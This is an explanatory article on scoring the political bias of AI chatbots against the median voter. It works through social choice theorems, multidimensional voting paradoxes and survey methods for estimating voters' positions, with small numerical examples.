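# Measuring political bias in language models against the median voter

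## Why a bias score needs a reference point, and what the median voter is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. People ask them about taxes, abortion and immigration, and the answers can lean towards one side of politics, which is usually called political bias. Researchers have looked for it in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and China, using quite different methods. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these methods. Some teams give the model a political questionnaire. Others have it rate transcripts of presidential debates, or compare its ordinary answers with the ones it gives while impersonating a partisan. One team asked for limericks about politicians and measured how friendly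 they were.

Tests of political bias in language models, whatever their method, tend to give a result such as "slightly left of centre", and its meaning depends on where the centre is. One well-studied candidate for the centre, from political science, is the median voter. If an electorate is ordered along one political dimension, the median voter is the one in the middle, with half of the other voters to the left and half to the right.

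### The chosen zero

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the true value. A kitchen scale that shows 510 grams for a 500-gram weight has a bias of +10 grams. Political questions have no agreed true value to measure from. People disagree, for example, about the right top rate of income tax.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude from this that political bias has no good definition, because people who call a model politically biased usually mean that it deviates from neutrality, and neutrality has no good definition. They report that political scientists avoid the term for this reason and instead measure ideology, the pattern in the positions someone expresses. Their study places 43 models among members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and a national sample of voters, which doesn't require defining a neutral point.

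For comparisons that is enough. "Model A answers to the left of model B" is true or false wherever the zero sits, just as one town lies east of another whichever meridian counts as zero. "Model A leans left" is a different kind of statement. It needs a zero, and somebody has to choose one. But the choice, once stated, also repairs the definition. "Five points to the left of the median American voter in 2024" is as definite as a longitude, even for a reader who thinks the median voter is wrong about everything. Whether that position deserves the name "neutral" is a separate dispute; *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, for one, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025)

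 denies it, on the ground that moderate views are a political position too.

Existing scores all have a zero of this kind, though some don't state it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a grid with an economic axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. Its zero is the origin of the grid, regardless of where voters stand. The study also raises the possibility that very small models score near the origin because their answers barely depend on the content of the questions, in which case a score of zero reflects noise rather than centrism. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit in which language models rated encyclopedia articles for neutrality on a five-point scale, had to include its own definition of neutrality in the instructions, based on Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule. When the researchers removed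 the definition and repeated the ratings on 100 pairs of articles, the results hardly changed. This suggests that the ratings don't depend much on the definition's wording, but without a definition they still depend on an unstated zero, which is whatever notion of neutrality the models learned in training. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) sets the zero at answers that win balanced approval from opposing groups.

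A bias score depends on the questions asked as well as the reference point. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models were left of centre on a questionnaire but near the centre on actual Swiss referendums.

### Voters on a line

The median voter is a concept from the spatial model of voting, which treats political positions as points in a policy space, in the simplest case a line. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) traces the left–right version of that line to the seating of the French National Assembly during the Revolution. A line can also represent a single quantity, such as a level of spending or the minimum school-leaving age.

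Each voter has an ideal point, the position on the line that the voter likes best. Voters' preferences are usually assumed to be single-peaked, meaning that of two positions on the same side of the ideal point, the voter prefers the closer one. On a graph of liking against position, the curve rises to one peak and falls on both sides. Someone whose ideal school-leaving age is 16 prefers 17 over 18, and 15 over 14. The assumption doesn't determine whether they prefer 14 or 17, because those ages are on opposite sides of the peak and the curve may be steeper on one side.

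Some voters' preferences have more than one peak. A voter who wants either to fight a war with full force or to withdraw, and likes fighting a limited war least, has two peaks on a line from withdrawal to full force. The assumption also requires that every voter have a single peak under the same ordering of the positions.

### The median voter theorem

Suppose five voters, A to E, have ideal points at 20, 35, 40, 65 and 70 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). C, at 40, is the median voter. They then vote on 40 against any other position.

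If the rival lies to the right of 40, then 40 is closer to A and B, whose ideal points are to the left of both options. They vote for 40, and so does C, whose ideal point is 40, which makes three votes out of five. If the rival lies to the left of 40, then 40 is closer to D and E, whose ideal points are to the right of both options, and they form a majority with C. So 40 beats every rival.

Single-peaked preferences are enough for the proof because it never compares a voter's preferences between positions on opposite sides of their peak. The proof works for any odd number of voters n, not just five, because the median voter and everyone on one side add up to at least (n + 1)/2, a majority. With an even number there are two middle voters, and no position from one's peak to the other's loses to any rival. In a large electorate, the gap between those peaks is usually too small to matter. However,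 the proof relies on positions lying on one line, and the result does not generally carry over to several issues at once.

Miller gives a stronger version for voters who always prefer the nearer of two positions, even when the two are on opposite sides of their peak. Among such voters, one position beats another exactly when the median voter prefers it. Suppose one chatbot's answers put it at 30 and another's at 55. The first is 10 points from C and the second is 15, and in a vote 30 wins with the support of A, B and C. Distance from the median therefore predicts which of two positions a majority would choose, while distance from an arbitrary origin does not. If preferences are only single-peaked, the position closer to the median is guaranteed to win only when both positions are on the same side of it.

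### Black's theorem and Downs's prediction

The theorem comes from a 1948 paper on group decisions by the Scottish economist Duncan Black. He considered a committee choosing among several motions. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) quotes the aim, which was to find "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority". Members vote on each pair of motions according to their true preferences, and the median member's favourite wins. The model does not include parties or campaigns.

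The American economist Anthony Downs brought parties into the theory, although the idea was older. In 1929 Harold Hotelling had argued that two competing shops on a main street will both end up in the middle, and that Republicans and Democrats behave in much the same way. His example, which Miller quotes, was the tariff. The Democrats could move towards the Republican position without fear of losing the free traders, who would still find them less bad than the Republicans.

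Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumed that parties want only to win office, and placed two of them at 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. If most voters are near the middle, both parties move to 50, because each gains more votes there than it loses among supporters at its own extreme who stay home in disgust. If voters are concentrated at the two ends, each party would lose more votes than it gained by moving to the middle, so the parties move apart. Downs therefore did not predict convergence in every case, although Hindmoor observes in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* that textbooks routinely credit him with the median voter theorem.

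The evidence for convergence is poor. Hindmoor points to surveys of party manifestos and government policy in which left and right parties remain distinct. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, counts more than a dozen assumptions behind the standard prediction, including a single round of voting and voters who consider only policy. If almost any of these assumptions is dropped, the parties separate. For instance, a candidate who must first win a primary has to please the party's own voters before facing the wider electorate. Grofman concludes that parties should not, in general, be expected to converge at the median.

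None of this affects Black's result, which concerns what a majority would choose, not what politicians will offer. A bias score needs only Black's result because it measures a chatbot against the median voter, so the distance between the Democratic and Republican parties is not an objection to it. However, if the electorate is split into two equal clusters, the median falls between them, where there are hardly any voters.

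### Why the median and not the mean

The mean is the more familiar average, and for the five voters it is (20 + 35 + 40 + 65 + 70) / 5 = 46. In a vote between 40 and 46, voters A, B and C choose 40, so the mean loses three to two.

The median also has the smallest total distance to the voters. Measured from 40, the distances are 20, 5, 0, 25 and 30, which add up to 80. Measured from 46 they are 26, 11, 6, 19 and 24, and the total is 86. The reason is the same head count that decides the vote. Each step to the right of 40 brings the position one point closer to D and E and takes it one point further from A, B and C, a net loss of one point per step, and six steps cost six points. (The mean minimises a different total, the sum of the squared distances: 1,770 from 46 against 1,950 from 40. Squaring gives far-off voters extra weight.)

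If E becomes more extreme and moves from 70 to 100, C is still in the middle and the median is still 40, but the mean rises to 52. The table shows how this affects the score of a model that stays at 43. The score here is the model's position minus the reference point, so a negative score means the model leans left.

| Reference point | Position with E at 70 | Model's score | Position with E at 100 | Model's score |
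|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 40 | +3 | 40 | +3 |
| Mean of the voters | 46 | −3 | 52 | −9 |
| Midpoint of the scale | 50 | −7 | 50 | −7 |

With the same answers, the model leans slightly right by the first row and left by the other two. Measured against the mean, its leftward lean triples because one voter changed her mind.

Another reason to use the median voter rather than the mean is that points on a left–right scale have no fixed size, so two sensible ways of building a scale may stretch it differently. Suppose a second researcher's scale spreads out the right-hand half, so that D lands at 80 and E at 90. The mean rises from 46 to 53, but C remains the median voter because the order of the voters has not changed. Stretching the scale can change how far a model is from the median voter but never which side of that voter it is on, whereas it can move a model from one side of the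 mean to the other.

The median is robust because it is insensitive to extreme positions, but that insensitivity is also the case for using the mean. If D and E both moved to the far right, at 95 and 100, the median would stay at 40, and a reader could fairly object that two fifths of the electorate had shifted a long way without moving the reference point. The mean would rise to 58. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1991) proves a "mean voter theorem": under certain conditions, the mean voter's favourite position cannot lose when a challenger needs 64% of the vote, and this holds in more than one dimension. Black did not insist on the median either. *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (Black 1991) argues that the best procedure picks the option that stands highest "on average" with the members, and that several procedures are acceptable because there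 are several concepts of average. The median is the better choice for a left–right scale with no natural unit and simple majorities as the test.

### From the theorem to a score

To score a chatbot against the median voter, a researcher has five things to do, in this order:

1. Choose the issues, and the items that will represent them, such as survey questions, bills or ballot measures.
2. Find the median voter's position on those issues from data about real voters.
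3. Put the same items to the chatbot and collect answers in a form that allows scoring.
4. Place the voters and the chatbot on a common scale, so that the same number means the same position for both.
5. Calculate the distance between the chatbot and the median voter, and decide whether departures to the left and to the right may cancel.

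## Choosing the issues: when a median exists and when it does not

Black's theorem assumes that every position lies on one line. Political questionnaires cover issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and a person's view on one does not determine their view on the others. Two issues form a plane, with one axis for each, and usually no position on a plane beats every rival. So an evaluator who picks the issues also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a median exists and where it lies.

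### Three voters and two budgets

Suppose a government has to decide how many extra billions to spend on health and on schools. Anna wants no extra spending, Ben wants 4 billion for health only, and Carla wants 4 billion for schools only. Written as (health, schools), their ideal points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance.

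| Package | Distance from Anna | Distance from Ben | Distance from Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

Ben and Carla vote for (2, 2) over (0, 0). Anna and Ben then vote for (2, 0) over (2, 2). Anna and Carla vote for (0, 0) over (2, 0), which returns the group to where it started and completes a majority cycle. The cycle occurs because a different pair forms the majority each time, even though each person votes consistently. This can't happen on a line, because the median voter belongs to every winning majority.

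### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a position in several dimensions can beat all its rivals. Miller gives the version for a plane, with an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points. One voter's ideal point must be at the winning position. The other voters must form pairs, with each pair's ideal points on opposite sides of that position, on a straight line through it. Any move away from the position then pleases at most one member of each pair, and the voter located there opposes it, so it never gets a majority.

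Adding two voters to the budget example would bring this about. If Dev's ideal point is (4, 4) and Ella's is (2, 2), then Anna and Dev are on opposite sides of Ella, and so are Ben and Carla. Ella's package therefore beats every other package. But if Dev wants 5 billion for schools instead of 4, then Anna, Carla and Dev all prefer (1.75, 2.2) to Ella's package, and every package in the plane can be beaten by another.

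The condition also applies to large electorates. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended it to electorates that form a continuous cloud of points. Every wedge drawn outwards from the central position must then hold the same share of voters as the opposite wedge, and they expect such a balance to be rare. One way to loosen the requirement is for several voters to share the central ideal point. In one of their examples, two voters at the centre make it unbeatable even though the other three don't pair off.

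### The McKelvey–Schofield theorem

The political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed in the late 1970s how badly majority rule can behave when no unbeaten position exists. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a series of majority votes can lead from almost any position to almost any other. The destination can even be one that every voter likes less than the starting point. Anna, Ben and Carla can get there in four votes (negative numbers are cuts):

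| Vote | Old package | New package | Majority for the new package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2.9, 2.9) | Ben and Carla |
| 2 | (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, −2.8) | Anna and Ben |
| 3 | (2.9, −2.8) | (−2.8, −2.8) | Anna and Carla |
| 4 | (−2.8, −2.8) | (6.7, 6.7) | Ben and Carla |

They end up spending 13.4 billion, although none of them wanted to spend more than 4 billion and all three would rather have kept (1, 1). Each vote moves the package almost to its mirror image across the line through two voters' ideal points. This brings it slightly closer to both of those voters, whatever happens to the third. Further votes can move the package arbitrarily far out.

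Schofield's result is about packages that change gradually instead of jumping. Miller points out that people often confuse the two results, even though with two issues gradual change essentially can't leave the Pareto set, the region where no change would suit everybody.

The common summary of the theorem as "anything can happen" overstates it, because whoever controls the agenda must know everyone's preferences, and the voters must act on tiny gains and never look ahead (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989, *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*). Nobody controls an agenda when scoring a chatbot, but the theorem still matters for a bias score because, where no position beats every rival, a reference point needs some other justification.

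### How the axes move the median

The obvious substitute is the issue-by-issue median, which lists the median on each issue separately. On health, the three voters want 0, 4 and 0 billion, so the median is 0. On schools they want 0, 0 and 4 billion, so the median is again 0. The issue-by-issue median is therefore (0, 0), or no extra spending.

Suppose a second evaluator asks about the same budget differently, with one question on how much extra the government should spend in total and another on how much more health should get than schools. The answers on the total are 0, 4 and 4 billion, with a median of 4. The answers on the difference are 0, 4 and −4 billion, with a median of 0. Together, these medians imply 2 billion each for health and schools, whereas the median from the first questionnaire is no new spending. The results differ even though both questionnaires collect the same information,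 since anyone who knows the total and the difference can work out the two budgets.

In geometric terms, the second evaluator has turned the axes by 45 degrees. As the axes turn from 0 to 45 degrees, the median moves along a circular arc from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and at 30 degrees it is about (1.7, 1). Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, worked out these arcs in general. In their example, a university department may hire a different person depending on whether it discusses candidates by seniority and method or by ideology and breadth of interests. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, show that a well-chosen rotation of the questions on a ballot can make voters better off.

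Some other centres stay at the same point when the axes are rotated. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves this for the mean and for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the voters. The table compares them for a chatbot that recommends an extra 1 billion for each of the two budgets, 2 billion in total.

| Reference point | Position | Total spending | Chatbot's total minus the reference |
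|---|---|---|---|
| Median of health and of schools | (0, 0) | 0 | +2 |
| Median of total and of difference | (2, 2) | 4 | −2 |
| Mean | (1.33, 1.33) | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Geometric median | (0.85, 0.85) | 1.69 | +0.31 |

The geometric median depends on how we weigh a change on one issue against a change on another, though it otherwise looks like a good compromise. A billion for health and a billion for schools are comparable, but it is much less clear how many billions equal one week in an abortion limit. The issue-by-issue median avoids this problem because it never compares issues. The mean avoids it too, but a few extreme voters can shift it a lot, as described earlier.

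Another option is to choose the axes at random. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) analyses a rule that rotates the axes by a random angle before taking the medians. Song cites an earlier result that the total distance from the voters to the resulting point is on average at most 4/π times the minimum, or about 27% more. The evaluator no longer chooses the axes, but two evaluators who follow the rule will get different reference points.

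### Anscombe's paradox

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found a separate paradox in yes/no questions, which may seem safer because they have no amounts to add or subtract. The usual example has five voters and three issues.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Number of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
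| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

On each issue three of the five voters say yes, so the issue-by-issue median is yes on all three, or YYY. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with YYY on two of the three issues. In a vote between YYY and its opposite, NNN, those three would choose NNN, and it would win three to two. A chatbot that answered no to everything would disagree with the majority on every issue, yet most voters would find it closer to their own views than a chatbot that always sided with the majority.

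Ostrogorski's paradox is a milder and more general version, in which the majority list loses to some other list that need not be its exact opposite. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that when this happens, every list loses to some other list. If a list departs from the majority on an issue, switching only that answer to the majority's produces a list that the majority prefers, because the two lists differ only on that issue. Only the majority list could therefore be unbeaten, and it loses. In the example, NNN beats YYY, YNN beats NNN, YYN beats YNN and YYY beats YYN, which is another cycle.

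The majority list still always matches at least as many individual answers as any other list. In the table, YYY matches 9 of the 15 answers and NNN matches 6. Similarly, no position on a line has a smaller total distance to the voters than the median. The issue-by-issue median therefore keeps one of the median voter's two advantages, the smallest total disagreement, but loses the other, which is beating every rival.

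How much this matters in practice depends on how divided the voters are. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes a "rule of three-fourths": Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majorities average at least 75% across the issues. In the example they average 60%. Baharav and colleagues add that Ostrogorski's paradox can't occur either if the majority reaches 75% on each issue. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, cite a proof that Anscombe's paradox is also impossible if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41% of the issues. A test of political bias will rarely meet these conditions, because evaluators look for questions that divide people, and an item on which 90% of voters agree does little to separate left from right.

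When the conditions fail, it is hard to tell whether the majority list is unbeaten. The number of possible lists grows from eight with three issues to about a trillion with forty, and Baharav and colleagues prove that the general problem is computationally hard. They also give a quick test for a special case in which the majority list is unbeaten. The test checks whether the issues can be ordered, with some reworded to swap yes and no, so that every voter answers yes up to some point and no from there on, or the reverse. Answers with this pattern are close to lying on one line.

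### The repairs and what they cost

The most common fix is to combine all the answers into a single left–right scale. That scale always has a middle position, called the overall median. If yes is the left-wing answer in the table above, the simplest scale counts the yeses. The five voters score 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the overall median is 1, while the issue-by-issue median scores 3. A chatbot that answers YYN scores 2, which puts it to the left of the overall median but to the right of the issue-by-issue median.

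A single scale can give voters with different opinions the same score. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all score 1, although any two of them disagree on two issues out of three. Someone who wants very high taxes and a complete halt to immigration may land in the middle of the scale, next to someone with mild views on both. The theorem guarantees that the overall median beats its rivals only if voters judge positions by their place on the scale, and voters who care about the separate issues may not.

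A more cautious fix is to score the chatbot separately on each issue. Each issue then has its own line and its own median, and the theorem applies to each. The evaluator gives up a single overall score, because combining the separate scores requires weights. Someone also still has to choose the axes, by deciding whether the issues are health spending and school spending or total spending and how it is split between the two.

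Constantinescu and Wattenhofer offer a compromise for yes/no issues. They prove that some list of positions always survives a vote while departing from the majority on fewer than half of the issues. A list survives if at least as many voters agree with more than half of it as disagree with more than half. With three issues, one change is enough. Four of the five voters agree with YYN on two of the three issues. But YNY and NYY do equally well, so an evaluator would have to choose among them arbitrarily, and each still loses to YYY in a direct vote.

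Political scientists have also tried replacing the missing point with a central region, such as the yolk. A median line has no more than half of the voters on either side, and a position is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For Anna, Ben and Carla, it is the circle that fits exactly inside their triangle, with its centre at (1.17, 1.17) and a radius of 1.17. The radius shows how far the voters are from satisfying Plott's condition, under which it would be zero.

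Even when no median exists, an evaluator can sometimes use the yolk to work out which of two chatbots a majority would prefer. Miller shows that one position is sure to beat another if the other is more than two radii further from the yolk's centre. The yolk also limits how far the issue-by-issue median can move when the axes are turned. Feld and Grofman prove that with m issues at right angles, this median always lies within √m radii of the centre. The point (0, 0) in the budget example is exactly at that limit, √2 radii away. With 20 issues the limit is about 4.5 radii, so the median is sure to be close to the centre only if the yolk is small.

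The yolk is often small in large groups. In simulations that Miller reports, with ideal points scattered at random, the yolk for several hundred voters has about a quarter of the radius of the yolk for most small groups. But the yolk can be large when voters are polarised. Miller also places 435 ideal points in two clusters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, much like the members of the US House of Representatives. The yolk is then much larger and lies against the inner edge of the left cluster. If one person moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would jump to the inner edge of the right cluster. A reference point that one person can move across the political spectrum is a poor basis for calling a chatbot biased.

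A popular shortcut for computing the yolk checks only the median lines that pass through two or more voters. Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, prove that with three or more issues, or an even number of voters, this shortcut can produce a yolk that is far too small, which makes the electorate look more united than it is. Earlier work they cite found that the error shrinks when there are many voters.

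The uncovered set consists of the positions that no other position covers. Position A covers position B if A beats B in a vote and also beats everything that B beats. A covered position is pointless to propose, since some alternative does at least as well against every opponent. The uncovered set always exists. McKelvey showed that it lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre, and in Miller's computations it usually extends only 2 to 2.5 radii.

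Experimental evidence suggests that real groups end up in the uncovered set. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) re-examines a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott in which small committees voted on points in a plane. None of the 16 theories that Fiorina and Plott tested had predicted the outcomes of one series well. Bianco and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 committees in that series had chosen a point inside the uncovered set. This is good evidence that majority rule tends towards the centre even when it has no stable winner.

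The region is a rather imprecise measure of chatbot bias, though. A chatbot inside it has no measurable lean, and one outside it can be scored by its distance from the edge. This is fair if the region is small. In another experiment with five participants, Bianco and colleagues moved a single ideal point, and the uncovered set shrank from about 64% of the Pareto set to 18%. If the region covers 64% of the positions anyone could sensibly defend, hardly any chatbot will count as biased.

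The single scale is the most practical fix for a headline score because it gives a definite zero and a direction. The separate issue scores belong next to it because they show when a chatbot leans left on one issue and right on another.

### What the evaluator has to decide

Even with a single scale, the choice of items affects the result. Suppose five voters and a chatbot each have a position on the economy and on immigration, from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and each gives the same answer to every item on a topic. Their overall position is the unweighted average of their answers. The last three columns show the overall positions with one item per topic, with three items on immigration and one on the economy, and with the reverse.

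| | Economy | Immigration | One item each | Three on immigration | Three on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Voter 2 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Voter 3 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Voter 4 | 60 | 90 | 75 | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| Voter 5 | 80 | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Median | 30 | 60 | 50 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| Chatbot | 40 | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Chatbot minus median | +10 | −10 | −5 | −10 | +5 |

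Two extra items on immigration move the overall median from 50 to 57.5 and double the chatbot's leftward lean. Two extra items on the economy move the median to 37.5, and the chatbot now leans right, although nobody's opinions have changed. The median voter also depends on the list, and is voter 2 in the first case, voter 5 in the second and voter 3 in the third. The separate scores of +10 and −10 stay the same because extra items on a topic don't alter the median for that topic.

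An evaluator can reduce the problem by fixing the topics first and giving each topic a set weight, however many items it has. Equal weights are still a choice, and voters may weight the topics differently. Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that found large differences between the parties in which issues people consider important. Weights can also resolve or create a paradox. If issue 1 in Anscombe's example counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, voter 3 switches sides and YYY beats NNN by three to two. When all voters share one set of weights, an unbeaten list must still agree with the majority on every issue, but this no longer has to hold when each voter has personal weights.

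The answer format also affects how close a chatbot appears to be to the median voter. Suppose the minimum wage is 10 dollars an hour and five voters would like it to be 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15 dollars. The median is 12. If a yes/no question proposes raising it to 15 dollars, only the last two voters are closer to 15 than to 10, so the majority says no. A chatbot that favours 10 dollars agrees with the majority and one that favours 14 does not, although both are 2 dollars from the median. If the question proposes 13 dollars instead, the majority says yes, and only the chatbot that favours 14 agrees. A yes/no question shows only which side of a threshold someone is on, so evaluators who use such questions need several thresholds, with some on each side of the likely median.

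Graded answers avoid this problem when the question is about an amount. But many surveys instead offer steps such as "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", which have no fixed unit. Researchers can still find the median answer on such a scale, but they can't measure how far other answers are from it.

Questions of fact belong in a separate test of accuracy, with the evidence as the reference point. An ideal point is what a voter would like to happen, and the answer to "has violent crime risen over the past ten years?" does not depend on what anyone would like. If most voters get the answer wrong, a chatbot that gets it right will be some distance from the median and will be scored as biased for being accurate. Some items mix fact and preference, such as "immigration is making the country less safe", which combines a claim about crime with an attitude to immigrants. Splitting such an item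 is better than dropping it. The claim about crime can go into the accuracy test, and a question about how many immigrants to admit can stay in the political one.

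## Finding the median voter in survey data

After choosing the items, the evaluator needs to know what voters think about them. Voters' ideal points aren't directly recorded, so the evaluator has to estimate the median from a survey, or from election results when there is no suitable survey. Referendum results are another option in countries that hold many referendums. A survey estimate depends on whom the survey counts, how it words the questions and how the evaluator turns answers into positions.

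### Whose median

"The median American voter" could be the middle person among all adults, among registered voters or among those who actually voted. These medians can differ. In a Pew poll shortly before the 2012 presidential election, most likely voters said the government was doing too many things, while a narrow majority of nonvoters wanted it to do more to solve problems. A chatbot that favours a more active government would be to the left of the median likely voter but on the same side as the median nonvoter.

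The gap between voters and nonvoters also changes between elections. Pew found that nonvoters in 2020 preferred Biden to Trump by 46% to 35%, a wider margin than Biden's among voters. In 2024, nonvoters preferred Trump to Harris by 44% to 40%. So an evaluator can't assume that adding nonvoters moves the median to the left.

Finding out who voted is difficult too. *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism* (Bafumi and Herron, 2010) uses a 2006 survey sample in which 6,149 people said they had voted and 544 said they had not. That is a reported turnout of about 92%, but only roughly 40% of eligible Americans voted in that year's midterm election. Some people claim to have voted when they haven't, and online political surveys attract people who follow politics. Bafumi and Herron judged the nonvoters too few to study and left them out.

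A chatbot's users would make a poor reference population, even though they are the people its answers reach. If conservatives stop using a chatbot because they find it too left-wing, the median of the remaining users moves left, and the chatbot's score improves without any change in its answers. Voters are the natural choice if the score is meant to reflect what would win an election, and all adults are if it is meant to reflect the views of everyone who lives under the resulting laws. Either choice is defensible as long as the evaluator says which one was used.

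### How wording moves a majority

The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, has tested the effect of question wording by splitting its sample at random. It asks one group whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asks the other the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, about a quarter of the first group said "too little", compared with nearly two thirds of the second. Changing the wording from "welfare" to "assistance to the poor" therefore changed the median answer to "too little".

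A survey can ask about "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and neither wording is the correct one. "Welfare" makes people think of particular programmes, while "assistance to the poor" makes them think of the people being helped. An evaluator can use both, but the chatbot must get exactly the same wording as the voters. If voters are asked about welfare and the chatbot about assistance to the poor, the difference in wording will look like a leftward lean.

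How left-wing or right-wing people look also depends on which policy a yes/no question proposes. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) examined a 2010 survey that asked separately about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to 15 dollars an hour. The people the paper classifies as moderates were the most likely to oppose both, so they would have looked left-wing on the first question alone and right-wing on the second.

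The layout of survey questions may affect how extreme voters appear. Bafumi and Herron found that members of Congress are more extreme than voters, whereas a 2009 study by Stephen Jessee, using a very similar statistical method, found voters more extreme than senators. Bafumi and Herron could not establish why the results differ, but one explanation they consider is that Jessee's survey summarised each bill in bullet points, which may have sharpened the contrast between the two sides and pushed people towards one or the other.

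### People without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no settled view on the issues that pollsters ask about and answer more or less at random. Fowler and colleagues identify a small group of such people. About 48% of them supported leaving the Paris climate agreement, and 48% also supported abolishing income tax, although abolishing income tax is much less popular than leaving the agreement in the country as a whole.

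On a single yes/no question, random answers have little effect on the median. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents have an opinion, and 49 of them say yes. The other 30 answer at random, and 15 of them say yes. The share saying yes is then 64% instead of 70%, but yes is still the majority answer.

Random answers distort the median more on a scale that combines many questions. Suppose there are 20 questions and a person's score is the number of conservative answers. Of the 70 people with opinions, 30 score below 13, 10 score exactly 13 and 30 score above it, so their median is 13. The 30 people who answer by tossing a coin score about 10 on average, and about 26 of them score below 13. About 56 of the 100 respondents are then below 13, so the overall median is too. Random answers pull the overall median towards the average score from coin tosses, which depends only on the list of questions.

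Leaving out everyone who answers "don't know" removes some of these people, but the result is then the median only of those who gave an opinion. A better remedy is to ask the same people the same questions again some months later. In *Moderates*, a reply to Fowler and colleagues' paper of the same title, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) point out that a single survey can't distinguish a conservative who truly supports abortion rights from one who ticked the wrong box. Repeating the survey helps to tell them apart, because people tend to give the same answer again when it reflects a real opinion. However, most large election surveys put most of their questions to a new sample each time.

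### From answers to a scale

The usual source for the American median is the Cooperative Election Study (CES), an online survey that universities run jointly. Aldahoul and colleagues took 46 questions in eight issue areas from its 2022 and 2024 editions, which each had about 60,000 respondents.

The simplest scale counts conservative answers, but this treats every question as equally informative. Political scientists normally use an item response model instead, a technique from educational testing. It estimates the chance that a person says yes from that person's position on the scale and from two features of the question:

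Pr(yes) = Λ(α + βθ)

Here θ is the person's ideal point, with larger values further to the right. The logistic function Λ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. α sets how likely a person at θ = 0 is to answer yes, and β sets how sharply the answer separates left from right. If β is 0, the answer does not depend on ideology. Only the answers are known at the start, so the computer searches for the values of θ, α and β that fit them best.

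Bafumi and Herron publish such curves for several questions from 2006. The table shows how likely people at three positions were to say no, calculated from two of those curves.

| Proposal | Left of centre (θ = −0.5) | Centre (θ = 0) | Right of centre (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing the Patriot Act, a law on surveillance and terrorism | 96% | 59% | 8% |
| Banning obesity lawsuits | 31% | 17% | 8% |

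Someone who opposed the Patriot Act was very probably not on the right. Opposition to a ban on obesity lawsuits is much weaker evidence of where a person stands, so it changes the model's estimate of their position less. As a result, the questions that best separate left from right have the most influence on where the median lies, even if voters care more about other questions.

### Weighting and sampling error

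Surveys reach some groups more easily than others. Weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups. To find a weighted median, the evaluator orders the respondents from left to right and adds up their weights until the sum passes half of the total.

The five voters from the first section are at 20, 35, 40, 65 and 70. If people like the last two are twice as common in the electorate, relative to the others, as they are in the sample, those two get a weight of 2 and the rest get a weight of 1. The weights total 7, so the median is the position where the running sum passes 3.5. The sum is 3 after the third voter and 5 after the fourth, so the median moves from 40 to 65.

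Bafumi and Herron weighted their respondents within each state to match exit polls on gender, race, income, education, party, ideology and approval of President Bush. If an exit poll included too many Democrats, this weighting would shift the estimated median to the left. It also can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a taste for answering political surveys. Even the listed traits can be hard to match. After weighting, 4.5% of respondents in the full 2006 survey had not finished high school, compared with 14.5% in another leading election survey from 2004.

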